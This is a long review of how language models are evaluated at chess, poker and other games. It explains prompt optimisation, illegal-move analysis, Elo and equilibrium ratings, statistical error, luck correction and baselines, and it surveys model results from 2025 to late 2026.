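A model that plays a game poorly might do better with a different prompt. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (October 2026) tested how much prompt optimization can improve results. They used half of 1,118 Lichess puzzles to search for better prompts and the other half for the final test. A puzzle counted as solved only if the model found every move of the solution. The prompt always gave the position in FEN, the side to move and the legal moves.

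Every search started from the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." Six optimisers, programs that search for better prompts, tried to improve it. Some rewrote the instruction, some added solved puzzles as examples, and some did both. They tested candidates on the training puzzles and kept the ones that scored best, while the models stayed unchanged. Optimisers that needed a model to propose new wording used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The whole study cost about $800.

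The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Original prompt | Best optimised prompt | Statistically significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 | 5.9 | no |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | 9.3 | yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 10.4 | yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 12.3 | no |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 16.3 | yes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 33.9 | yes |
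| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | none better | no |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | 32.7 | no |

Even these gains are somewhat inflated, because each "best" prompt is the winner among up to six on the same test puzzles, and Lesort and colleagues didn't adjust their significance tests for the number of comparisons. The gain for DeepSeek V4 Pro could be chance, since only one of six optimisers raised its score significantly. The gain for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite is more reliable, since four optimisers did so. When prompts found for one model were used with another, 31 of 49 transfers raised the average score and 16 lowered it. The prompt found for Jev 1.13 raised the scores of all seven other models, while the one that helped Flash Lite most lowered the scores of five of the other seven. Optimisation can also lower the score of the model it is meant for. One optimiser, which adds solved puzzles as examples,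 cut GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 31.7% to 23.2%.

Better prompts raised puzzle scores by up to 7.6 percentage points but did not measurably improve play. The researchers had three of the models that improved on puzzles play Stockfish three times from each of ten starting positions, for up to ten moves per game. They measured how much worse each move was than Stockfish's choice, in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Flash Lite's average loss went from 56 to 53, DeepSeek's from 4,608 to 4,517 and Qwen's from 7,094 to 7,030. None of these changes was significant. The large averages come from moves that allowed or missed a checkmate. Qwen was checkmated in 9 of 30 games instead of 14, which may be a real improvement, but the games were too few and too short to show it.

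### What an illegal move means

The software may reject a model's move as illegal because the model has lost track of the board, doesn't know a rule, or wrote a legal move in a form the software couldn't read.

Formatting errors are the easiest to identify, provided the software counts unreadable replies separately. In *ChessArena* games without a list of legal moves, 51.1% of o3's replies were unreadable and 1.6% were illegal. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 were 1.4% and 40.8%. Both models lose games to the same retry rule, but o3 needs a better output format, while DeepSeek-V3 needs to understand the position better. The count also depends on which notation the software accepts, since an interface that accepts only UCI will treat "Re3+", a valid move in SAN, as unreadable.

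Kolasani and colleagues showed that formatting errors can hide much of a model's chess ability. They combined Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often broke the rules of the interface, with GPT-4.1 models, which followed them well but played poorly. The GPT-4.1 models also suggested moves, and one of them wrote the final reply. Gemini alone scored 41.9% against an opponent that played random moves, while the combination scored 78.9% with no forfeits.

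A model may make an illegal move because it misread the board or because it doesn't know a rule, and telling which requires a closer look at the move. LLM CHESS reproduces an error message sent after Black played b6c5 in a position where the piece on b6 is a white knight, so that model was wrong about the board. Another error message in the paper responds to d5e4, where Black does have a pawn on d5 but e4 is empty. Pawns move diagonally only to capture, so either the model didn't apply that rule or it believed there was a white piece on e4. Asking the model what stands on e4 would help distinguish the two.

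*ChessArena* systematically tests whether models can name a piece and list its legal moves. Qwen3-235B named the piece correctly in 80.5% of questions, but only about half of the moves it listed were legal. GPT-4.1 named 98% of the pieces correctly, and 89% of its listed moves were legal. Misidentified pieces don't fully explain Qwen3-235B's illegal moves, though some of its errors with sliding pieces may come from missing another piece in the path.

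Changing the interface also helps explain illegal moves. If they stop once the prompt shows the current board every turn, the model was losing track of the position. If they continue, it either can't read the format or doesn't apply the rules. Comparisons need similar positions because the rate of illegal moves can vary with the number of pieces on the board. In *ChessArena*, 5.5% of replies were illegal moves when at least 24 pieces were on the board and 1.6% when there were 12 or fewer.

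A low illegal-move rate does not prove that a model plays well. Jev 1.13 picks from the listed options instead of writing text, so it can't make an illegal move, but it solved only 7% of the puzzles. In 30 games against Stockfish with the original prompt, Qwen3.8 27B made no illegal moves in 275 attempts but was checkmated 14 times.

### What to disclose about an interface

A reader can interpret a game result only if the report gives:

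- the full prompt, with one position exactly as the model received it
- the move notations that the software accepts
- whether the model sees the current board, the earlier moves or both, and whether it has to ask for them
- whether it gets a list of legal moves
- how many replies it has per move, and what the error message contains
- the limits on time and length, and how a timeout counts
- the reasoning setting, and every tool the model can use
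- whether anyone tuned the prompt, for which model and on which positions
- the number of unreadable replies, illegal moves and timeouts, and how many games each of them ended

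## Scoring the play

The simplest score for a model is the share of games it wins. Chess also has draws, so testers usually count a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, and report the average. This number depends heavily on the opponent and on how the games end.

Against Kolasani and colleagues' random opponent, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max drew 29 of its 30 games and lost one, for a score of 48%. DeepSeek-R1 won seven by checkmate, drew five and forfeited the other 18, for a score of 32%. Qwen2.5-Max scored higher even though it never checkmated an opponent that chose its moves at random. Its games lasted 197 plies on average, close to the limit of 200.

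Similar numbers of losses can also have different causes. In *ChessArena*, GPT-4.1 lost 44 Blitz games when it had a list of legal moves, 32 of them by checkmate. It lost 38 when it didn't have the list, 34 of them by forfeit.

### Elo ratings

An Elo rating combines results against different opponents into one number. If a player's rating is *d* points above the opponent's, the formula predicts

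expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player has an expected score of 50% against an equal opponent, 64% with a lead of 100 points and 91% with a lead of 400. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) reports a gap of 626 points between Queen, a model trained for chess, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher-rated model's expected score is therefore 1/(1 + 10^(−626/400)), or about 97.4%. This differs from the chance of winning because a draw counts as half a win, so 95 wins and five draws in 100 games would produce almost the same figure.

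Testers run the formula backwards to get a rating from results. A model that scores 24 points in 32 games against a 1500-rated engine has scored 75%, which corresponds to a lead of 191 rating points, so its rating is 1691. With several opponents, Kolasani and colleagues keep the opponents' ratings fixed and find the rating at which the model's expected scores add up to its actual score.

The method can't properly rate a player that loses every game, because a lower rating always fits the results better. Bhaskar and colleagues list a small chess model called C1-4B at 514, with an asterisk because it lost all 32 games. Two cut-down versions of Queen have the same starred 514. Yet on puzzles, C1-4B's first move avoided a serious mistake 43% of the time, compared with 10% and 1% for the other two. The test imposes 514 as a floor, and the three models may differ a lot in strength below it.

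### How large the error is

Suppose a model plays 32 games against an equal opponent, with no draws. Each result is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the average has a standard error of 0.5/√32, or 8.8 percentage points. Near 50%, one percentage point corresponds to about seven rating points, so the rating has a standard error of about 61 points and a 95% confidence interval of about ±120 points.

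For other opponents, the standard error is 174 divided by the square root of the sum of *E*(1 − *E*) over all games, where *E* is the expected score in each game. Games between mismatched players add little to the sum because their results were nearly certain before play.

| Rating gap to the opponent | Expected score of the stronger player | Standard error after 32 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 61 |
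| 100 | 64.0% | 64 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 72 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 107 |
| 626 | 97.4% | 191 |

Draws make the error smaller. If half of the 32 games against an equal opponent end in draws, it falls to about 43 points.

Bhaskar and colleagues had each model play four games against each of eight engines, whose ratings ranged from 1978 to 2865. By the formula above, the ratings of GPT-5.6 Sol (2071) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (2201) each have a standard error of about 90 points. Their 130-point gap is about one standard error of the difference, so the test doesn't settle which of the two plays better. Queen's lead over Sol, about five standard errors, is certainly real. Halving the error takes four times as many games, and a game with Sol often cost more than $15.

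The formula for the error assumes that the games are independent, an assumption that language models can easily violate by playing the same opening repeatedly. Forty near-copies of one game contain much less information than 40 different games. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Game Arena*, a technical report on the platform of that name, that the models all favoured the Sicilian Defence. The researchers added a second version of the chess test that starts from 20 popular openings.

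### Anchors and rating scales

The Elo formula predicts results using only the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change its predictions. To give the ratings a fixed meaning, testers have the model play opponents whose ratings they already know.

Kolasani and colleagues tested models against Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable skill levels. Its developers estimate level 1 at 250 points on chess.com's scale and add 125 points for each further level. OpenAI's o3 at low reasoning effort got a rating of 758, compared with an average of 611 for chess.com's users.

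That rating is not very reliable. Against level 5 (750 points) o3 scored 71.9%, which on its own implies a rating of about 950. Against level 10 (1375 points) it scored 3.0%, which implies about 805. The overall rating is lower than both, so o3 must have done worse than expected against the weakest levels. The ratings also include 35 points to compensate for the models always playing Black. Kolasani and colleagues base this on White scoring about 54% between equal players, but under the Elo formula 54% corresponds to only 28 points.

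Ratings from chess.com, Lichess and over-the-board tournaments aren't comparable, because each comes from a separate pool of players with its own starting ratings and time limits. The median Grandmaster has a Lichess blitz rating of 2730, according to Bhaskar and colleagues. Over the board, a player needs to reach 2500 to earn that title, and only a few dozen people in the world are near 2730. Subtracting a constant doesn't make the ratings comparable, because the difference between two scales changes with playing strength.

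Testers have published three widely different ratings for o3, each on its own scale. It has 758 on the chess.com scale, an "estimated human rating" of 1686 in the first Game Arena ranking of 2025, according to the news site Chessdom, and 1009 in the 2026 report by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, where the weakest model has 0. The interfaces also differed, and perhaps the reasoning effort, so the ratings are compatible.

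A good anchor has to win some games and lose some. *ChessArena* included Maia-1100, a program that imitates human players rated around 1100, and Maia never lost to a language model. Maia was therefore stronger than the models, but the results give only a rough idea of how much stronger.

### When models play only each other

Many rankings come from games between language models, which are a cheap way to get opponents of similar strength. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Who is a Better Player*, had 20 models play five board games. In each game, every model met every other once, and they ran the whole tournament three times, for 2,850 games in all. After each game, both players' ratings changed:

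new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected score)

In the Elo rating system, *K* sets how much one game can change a player's rating. If *K* is 32, a win between equal players raises the winner's rating by 16 points and lowers the loser's by 16. The final ratings depend on the order of the games, so Zhou and colleagues shuffled the order for each of three runs and averaged the results.

Game Arena avoids the problem by fitting all the ratings at once. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same formula for the expected score and finds the ratings that make all the results most likely, so the order of the games doesn't matter. Each model in a pair plays White 20 times.

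Either method ranks the models without showing whether any of them plays well. The top model in the 2026 report, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, is rated 1325, meaning 1,325 points above the weakest model listed, so every rating would shift if the weakest model dropped out. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore also matched the models against Stockfish at several skill levels and converted the results using a published rating list for engines. They warn that the conversion is less reliable for models outside the range of those levels.

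### A beats B, B beats C, C beats A

A rating system with one number per player can't represent a cycle. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and C beats A 90% of the time, all three get the same rating, and the formula predicts a 50% chance of winning in games that are really 90–10.

Elo can also mislead in milder cases. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes a case where player C usually beats both A and B, and A beats only B, yet A and C have equal ratings. This happens, for example, if C scores 60% against each of the others and A scores 80% against B. When everyone plays everyone equally often, ratings depend only on total points, and A and C both collect 1.2 points per round. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that many real games have a clear order of strength, but differences in strength don't add up the way Elo assumes. If A scores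 60% against B and B scores 60% against C, Elo ratings that fit both results predict 69% for A against C, whatever A really scores.

*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that when players have no consistent order of strength, their long-run ratings also depend on how often each pair meets. Adding copies of one player has a similar effect. In rock-paper-scissors the three options are equal, but if a second rock joins a round-robin tournament, paper wins two of its three games and comes first.

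It is hard to say how often language models form loops because of their play rather than by chance. Zhou and colleagues counted an average of eight loops per tournament in chess and 93 in Gomoku, a game of getting five stones in a row. They see the loops as a sign that the models' skill is unstable, but each pair met only once per tournament. If three equally strong players each meet once, with no draws, they will form a loop a quarter of the time by chance. Drawn games didn't count towards loops, which may be why chess had so few.

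The poker results in Game Arena are better evidence that a ranking can hide how two particular models do against each other. GPT-5 mini lost by far the most chips of the ten models, but it won 65% of its 200 matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which is more than four standard errors above 50%.

### Equilibrium ratings

The alternative to rating a model against the average entrant is to rate it against the opponents a sensible competitor would choose. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, treat the evaluation as a game in which each player picks a model to compete on their behalf. An equilibrium is a set of choices, possibly random, from which no player gains by switching alone. A model's rating is what a player would gain or lose by switching to that model while the others keep their equilibrium choices.

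In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the equilibrium is to pick each option a third of the time. Each option's rating is its average score against that mix, which is 0 for all three. Adding a second rock splits rock's third between the two rocks and leaves paper at 0. A new option that draws with scissors and loses to rock and paper would get (0 − 1 − 1)/3, or −0.67. Nobody would pick it at equilibrium, so beating it wouldn't raise anyone's rating. Under Elo, by contrast, a developer can move up the ranking by specialising in beating the most common kind of opponent.

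A game can have several equilibria, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. The usual rule picks the one that spreads probability most evenly, but that would give two copies of rock twice the weight of one. Liu and colleagues changed the rule to treat near-identical options as one. An older method, Nash averaging, already ignored copies in two-player games, but *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that earlier attempts to extend it to more players lost this guarantee.

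Game Arena uses the method for Werewolf, and the leaderboard in Kelly's post has a column headed "Equilibrium Rating". Each game has eight players: two werewolves, four villagers, a doctor who can protect someone, and a seer who secretly learns who the werewolves are. A model's win rate depends on both its skill and its luck in getting a good role. From 31,472 games, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues estimated how much each model contributes in each role. Their estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the seer was negative, perhaps because it had trouble passing on what it knew without drawing suspicion.

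An equilibrium rating doesn't predict the score between two particular models, and it still depends on which models have entered, since a strong newcomer can change the equilibrium. Game Arena keeps the Bradley–Terry ratings for chess, so a cycle there would still distort them.

### Scoring single moves

A result is one number for a whole game, whereas an engine can score every move. Centipawn loss is the difference between the engine's evaluation after its own best move and its evaluation after the player's move. If White could have kept an advantage of 50 centipawns but is 70 behind after the move, the loss is 120. Testers usually report the average over all moves. In Go, they can do the same calculation in points, using KataGo's estimate of the final margin.

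The trouble is that a centipawn isn't always worth the same. Lichess converts an evaluation *c* into a chance of winning, in per cent:

Win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × *c*))

A move that loses 300 centipawns in an equal position cuts the chance of winning from 50% to 25%. The same loss from a 1,500-centipawn advantage lowers the chance only from 99.6% to 98.8%. If a game includes a few moves of the second kind, its average centipawn loss is a poor measure of how the player handled the close positions.

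Checkmate also has to be given an arbitrary value in centipawns. Kolasani and colleagues count any forced mate as 1,000, so a player who goes from an advantage of 1,500 to a forced mate appears to lose 500. In Lesort and colleagues' tests, allowed or missed checkmates pushed two models' average losses into the thousands.

Scoring moves by winning chances avoids most of this, but papers label the drops differently. Kolasani and colleagues follow Lichess in calling a drop of 10 percentage points an inaccuracy, 20 a mistake and 30 a blunder, while Bhaskar and colleagues call a drop of 10 a mistake. The engine's settings also affect the score, because a deeper search may change the evaluation of a move. Only legal moves have a centipawn loss, so a model that forfeits with an illegal move on move 12 may still score well on the eleven moves before it.

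Agreement with an engine is easier to compute. It is the share of positions where the model picks the engine's first choice. It understates a player who often chooses a different but equally good move. Bhaskar and colleagues collected 1,000 positions in which at least five moves were within three percentage points of the best one, and Queen picked the same move as Leela in only 46.2% of them. On 1,000 ordinary positions from human games, Queen avoided a mistake 97.1% of the time. Agreement also doesn't measure how bad the model's other moves are. In Kolasani and colleagues' tests, o4-mini at medium effort chose Stockfish's first move 19.5% of the time and blundered on 4.2% of its moves, while GPT-4.1-mini chose it 4.1% of the time and blundered on 31.3%. The difference in blunders matters much more in a game than the difference in agreement. Testing each position once also can't show whether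 a model would find the move again. Two measures of this are pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all *k* do.

Testers can also ask a model who is winning and by how much, and measure its error as the difference between its answer and the engine's evaluation. Like centipawn loss, an error in centipawns doesn't reflect how much the mistake matters. If the model answers +1,400 and the engine has +900, the error is 500, but both evaluations mean that White is almost certain to win. The error is also 500 if the model answers +250 and the engine has −250, although the model has then picked the wrong winner. A model that always answers "equal" will have a small average error if most test positions are balanced, so testers should check that a model beats this constant answer. Judging well doesn't guarantee playing well, because a player can know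 that a position is winning without finding the move that wins.

### Luck in card games

Suppose two models each play 100 games of Doudizhu against the same opponents, and one wins 41 while the other wins 43. The standard error is √(0.41 × 0.59/100), or 4.9 percentage points, for the first result and 5.0 for the second. The standard error of the difference is √(4.9² + 5.0²), or 7.0 points, so a two-point gap is too small to show that the second model is better. Each model would have to play nearly 5,000 games for that gap to be twice its standard error.

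Scores are noisier in poker because a few large pots can decide a match. The poker program of Provost and colleagues beat Slumbot, an earlier champion program, by 19.4 big blinds per hundred hands. After 150,000 hands, the uncertainty in that figure was still 4.1, close to the margin of about five by which a strong professional wins.

The simplest way to correct for the luck of the deal is to play each deal twice with the seats swapped. In Doudizhu, model A plays the landlord against two farmers played by model B, and then B plays the landlord with the same cards. If the landlord wins both times, the deal probably favoured the landlord, and neither model gains. Swapping matters even when both sides have good cards, because the landlord and the farmers need different skills.

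In Game Arena's poker matches, each pair of models plays 10,000 deals twice, swapping cards the second time, which makes 900,000 hands for ten models. The hands come in blocks of 100, and a model sees all the earlier hands in its block, including the opponent's cards, so that it can adapt. Hands within a block are not independent, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues estimate the error by resampling whole blocks. Swapping doesn't remove all the luck, because the two plays of a deal diverge as soon as the models make different choices.

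AIVAT, the method Provost and colleagues use to adjust for luck, corrects for individual chance events. Suppose a player's position is worth 20 chips on average across the possible next cards, and the card dealt raises it to 100. AIVAT subtracts the 80 chips of luck from the result. These corrections average zero over many hands, so they don't favour either side, even if the estimates of value are poor. AIVAT can also correct for the engine's random choices, because the engine's exact probabilities are known. A language model normally can't supply such probabilities, so the method is less effective when two models play each other.

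A model's rank can also depend on whether the score counts chips or matches won. Grok 4 came third in Game Arena's poker, winning 27.1 big blinds per hundred hands, but it won most of its matches against only three of its nine opponents. Much of its profit came from large wins over weak players such as GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches.

The choice of opponent can even reverse the ranking of two models. In Game Arena, Grok 4 did much better than Gemini 3 Pro, which lost 15.2 big blinds per hundred hands. Against the program of Provost and colleagues, Grok 4 lost about 60 and Gemini 3 Pro about 30, though Grok's result has an uncertainty of 15, so the reversal isn't certain. The stacks were also twice as large in the second test. Still, there is good reason to expect such reversals, because the program plays close to an equilibrium. It profits from an opponent's bad bets but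 doesn't adapt to exploit its habits.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always picks rock breaks even on average against an opponent who picks at random, but loses every game to one who notices the habit. Provost and colleagues found a similar habit in GPT-5.3's poker play. Before the shared cards were dealt, it re-raised only with its very best hands. An observant opponent could fold to those re-raises, but their test doesn't penalise the model for being predictable.

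### Baselines

A score means little without the scores that simple players get on the same test, starting with a player that makes random legal moves. A random player scores 50% against another random player, so Qwen2.5-Max's 48% was no better than random play. Kolasani and colleagues rated the random player at −122 on the chess.com scale after it played 1,000 games against each of Dragon's four lowest levels. In *ChessArena*, the random player picks a top-three move 14.8% of the time, so a model's rate has to be higher than that to count as skill.

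In some games, random play is too low a bar. Provost and colleagues also tested players that follow a single fixed rule:

| Player | Big blinds won per hundred hands |
|---|---|
| Always folds when it can | −64.6 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −189.7 |
| Always checks or calls | −241.1 |
| Random | −284.9 |
| Always bets everything | −380.6 |

GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 Nano play much better than the random player, but both would have lost less by folding every hand. A tester who compared them only with the random player would have concluded that the models had learned something useful about poker.

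A weak engine is the most informative opponent for most models, because a game reveals the most about a model's strength when its expected score is near 50%. An engine with adjustable levels is better still, since the tester can raise the level as models improve. Running the weak engine through the same puzzles and single positions as the models also provides a baseline for interpreting results such as a centipawn loss of 80.

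A strong engine's play shows what a near-perfect score looks like, although match results against it are of little use because most models lose every game. For agreement, that score is well below 100%, because two strong engines often prefer different moves in the same position. In poker, a program playing against itself must break even over the long run, so Provost and colleagues' best model, at −16 big blinds per hundred hands, is still far below the reference score of 0.

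## How well general-purpose models play now

The strongest general-purpose models of late 2026 play chess about as well as strong amateurs on the chess site Lichess, still far below grandmasters and engines. At two-player poker they lose to a strong program, though much more slowly than the models of 2023 did. There is little evidence on how well current models play Doudizhu or full-board Go. As far as outsiders can tell, none of these models were specially trained for the games.

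### Chess in 2025

In 2025, Kolasani and colleagues matched language models against a chess engine. The best, OpenAI's o3 at low reasoning effort, was rated 758 on the chess.com scale. The other models were all rated below the site's average. Magnus Carlsen, the site's top-rated player, was rated 2839.

Most models did not advance to games against the engine. Against an opponent that moved at random, the 15 reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and the 29 other models won 0.7%. Only o3 at medium effort won all 30 of its games. Kolasani and colleagues didn't test that version against the engine, so the 758 rating probably understates how well the best model of the time could play.

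None of the 13 models in *ChessArena* beat Maia-1100. Despite its name, that chess program plays at about 1600 on Lichess, roughly the average for human players there. On *ChessArena*'s own scale, where every new player starts at 1500, Maia-1100 was rated 2220, o3 1948 and a player making random moves 1524. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B was rated 1483, below the random player, even though its prompt listed the legal moves.

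The gap between o3 and the other general models was wider on puzzles. On a set of 1,008 Lichess puzzles, in which every move had to match the solution, o3 solved 55.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the next best general model with 14.0%, while Maia solved 74.6%.

### Three models against eight engines

In October 2026 Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton University compared Queen, their specially trained chess model, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. The three general-purpose models ran at high reasoning effort. Their prompt gave the current position and the earlier ones in FEN, without a list of legal moves. It asked for an analysis, the best move, the expected line of play, a few other promising moves and an evaluation.

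Each model played 32 games against the eight engines, half as White and half as Black. Half the games started from 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 and half from the Queen's Gambit Declined. The weakest opponent was Stockfish limited to ten positions per move, and the strongest was a Leela network that searched 10,000.

Bhaskar and colleagues also gave the models 1,000 tactical puzzles and 1,000 ordinary positions from human games. They again counted a move as a mistake if it lowered the expected win rate by ten points.

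| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating (Lichess blitz) | 2201 | 2071 | 1822 |
| Points out of 32 that the rating implies | about 10 | about 7½ | about 3 |
| Puzzles: first move not a mistake | 82.5% | 81.9% | 53.5% |
| Puzzles: no mistake in the whole line | 66.9% | 65.1% | 35.6% |
| Ordinary positions: first move not a mistake | 89.0% | 86.8% | 73.6% |
| Ordinary positions: no mistake in the whole line | 63.0% | 61.5% | 47.1% |

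The median FIDE Master, a title two ranks below Grandmaster, has a Lichess blitz rating of 2470. The Elo formula gives Gemini an expected score of about 18% against such a player.

Luna scored about three points out of 32, so its rating has a standard error of about 114. Sol's 249-point rating lead is less than two standard errors of the difference, so the games alone leave some doubt about it. The puzzles remove that doubt, because a gap of 28 percentage points over 1,000 positions is too large to be chance.

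Gemini made a mistake on 11% of the ordinary positions, a rate of about four mistakes in a 40-move game. The figures for whole lines may be lower because a line has several moves that can each go wrong, rather than because of poor foresight. With an 89% chance of getting each move right, the chance of getting four in a row right is about 63%.

### GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4

Bhaskar and colleagues didn't test the newest models. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, an online ranking that includes models released up to November 2026, has ratings for some of them. The ranking fixes the ratings of a few programs, such as Maia-1100 at 1628, and calculates the models' ratings from games against those programs and against each other. The prompt includes the position, the earlier moves and the model's own previous reasoning. After an illegal move the model gets one more try,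 and a second illegal move loses the game.

| Model and reasoning effort | Released | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | Nov 2026 | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | Feb 2026 | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, medium | Oct 2026 | 2025 | 1902–2148 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | Sep 2026 | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | Nov 2026 | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
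| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | Sep 2023 | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | Jul 2026 | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 1334 | 1079–1589 | 27 |

Only Astra has played enough games for a fairly precise rating. It won 22, drew 11 and lost 28. Fable 5.2 may be as strong as Astra or a few hundred points weaker. Its rating at medium effort, 1198, comes from a single lost game, so it means almost nothing.

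Gemini 4 Carbon leads the models, but 13 games are too few to distinguish it from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is nine months older. The drop in price is clearer, from $3.95 a game with Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort to about 35 cents with Carbon at medium effort.

A model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it plays chess. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, the 2023 model that Carlini found to play like a skilled human, is still rated higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, though their rating intervals overlap. The older model writes no reasoning and costs less than four cents a game.

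### How much of the rise is real

The best published chess rating rose from 758 in 2025 to 2201 in October 2026. Part of that rise comes from comparing a chess.com rating with a Lichess one, and a model at low effort with one at high effort. The interfaces differed too, because Kolasani and colleagues made the models ask for the board and the legal moves.

Comparing the same two models within one ranking gives a fairer estimate. In *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, o3 is rated 1334 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2178, a gap of 844 points. The intervals are wide, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 500 to 1,200. On this estimate, a little over half of the 1,443 points is real improvement, and the rest comes from differences between the tests. The comparison is still imperfect because the ranking doesn't list o3's reasoning effort.

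The two 2026 tests give some models ratings that differ by far more than the margins of error. All ratings below are for high reasoning effort.

| Model | Bhaskar and colleagues (Lichess blitz) | *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 2178 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 1587 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 735 |

A difference in scales can't explain this, because it would move all three models in the same direction by similar amounts. The prompts are a more likely cause. Bhaskar and colleagues asked for a written analysis with candidate moves, while the online ranking requires one move, and the GPT-5.6 models may reason less when the answer is short. The bottom of the online scale is also partly arbitrary, because its random player is rated 400, the lowest rating Lichess allows. This makes ratings like Luna's 735 less trustworthy than those close to Maia's.

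Reasoning effort can change a model's rating more than a year of progress does. In the online ranking, Gemini 3 Pro Preview is rated 623 at medium effort and 1963 at high effort, after at least 34 games at each setting. Luna goes from 735 at high effort to 1585 at the next setting up. But more effort doesn't always help. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is rated between 378 and 523 at every setting from low to extra high, well below o3, which is a year older.

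*ChessBench* (2026) puts Gemini 3.1 Pro at only 1149. It is a digest of a chess test's results, written by Anthropic's Claude in July, and it gives few details of how the test worked. The digest attributes the low ratings to illegal moves, but its own numbers fit this explanation poorly. GPT-5.4 had the best record for legal play but a rating of 1029, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had a worse record and the highest rating. The digest also reports that giving a Claude Opus model a list of legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. A change that large could easily shift a rating by hundreds of points.

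Progress has also been uneven across models. Of the 141 entries in the online ranking, 70 rank below the random player. Most of these are older models or models running without reasoning. The random player has won 1,458 of its 2,003 games. Random moves rarely lead to checkmate, so most of those wins must be forfeits.

### Game Arena from August 2025 to November 2026

Game Arena opened with a knockout chess tournament on 5–7 August 2025. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025), a preview on chess.com, listed the entrants as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, o3, o4-mini, Claude 4 Opus, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. The day before the tournament, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, warned that language models played games "not very well atm!"

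OpenAI's o3 won all twelve of its games in the Kaggle Game Arena chess exhibition, beating Kimi K2, o4-mini and then Grok 4 in the final, each by 4–0 (Chessdom, *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*). This is strong evidence that o3 was better than those three opponents. But o3 never met Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reached the semifinals, so the tournament could not rank the whole field.

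The official ranking came from a separate series in which every model played every other. Google had planned more than 100 matches for each pair, but the organisers later gave the number as 40 or more, according to Chessdom. If two models are equally strong and never draw, the standard error of the score is about 8 percentage points after 40 matches, compared with 5 after 100.

Kelly reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had taken the top two places in chess by 2 February 2026. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues (2026) rated Gemini 3 Pro Preview 316 points above o3, the undefeated winner in August. Under the Elo formula, a gap that size gives o3 an expected score of about 14%.

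The same two Gemini models also led at Werewolf, on a leaderboard dated 22 January 2026. Kelly credits them with gaining their teammates' support. Google has an interest in these results, since it owns the platform and makes the winning models. In chess, though, two independent sources, Bhaskar and colleagues and the online ranking, also put a Gemini model first among general-purpose models.

The results in poker were different. Game Arena held a tournament for the top eight models on its poker leaderboard, with the final on 4 February. In the ranking that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues published, Gemini 3 Pro lost chips overall and xAI's Grok 4 came third.

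The latest results come from the suite that Plomecka and colleagues described in November 2026. In its first release, GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 at chess and poker, though their overall ratings were almost identical.

### Poker outside Game Arena

OpenAI's models came first in three other poker tests. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* describes a five-day event that o3 won against eight other chatbots, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the models played reasonably but had trouble with bluffing, basic arithmetic and position (the advantage of acting after the opponents). A single tournament is weak evidence, because a few large pots can decide it.

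Vals AI's *Poker Agent* is a larger test, in which 17 models played 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables. GPT-5.2 had the highest rating, but it only marginally outscored Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast and cost much more per hand.

Both tests only rank models against each other. In March 2026, Provost and colleagues measured models' strength against a fixed opponent, their company's poker program. The table gives the results, adjusted for luck.

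| Model | Big blinds lost per hundred hands | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high effort | 16.0 | ±3.0 |
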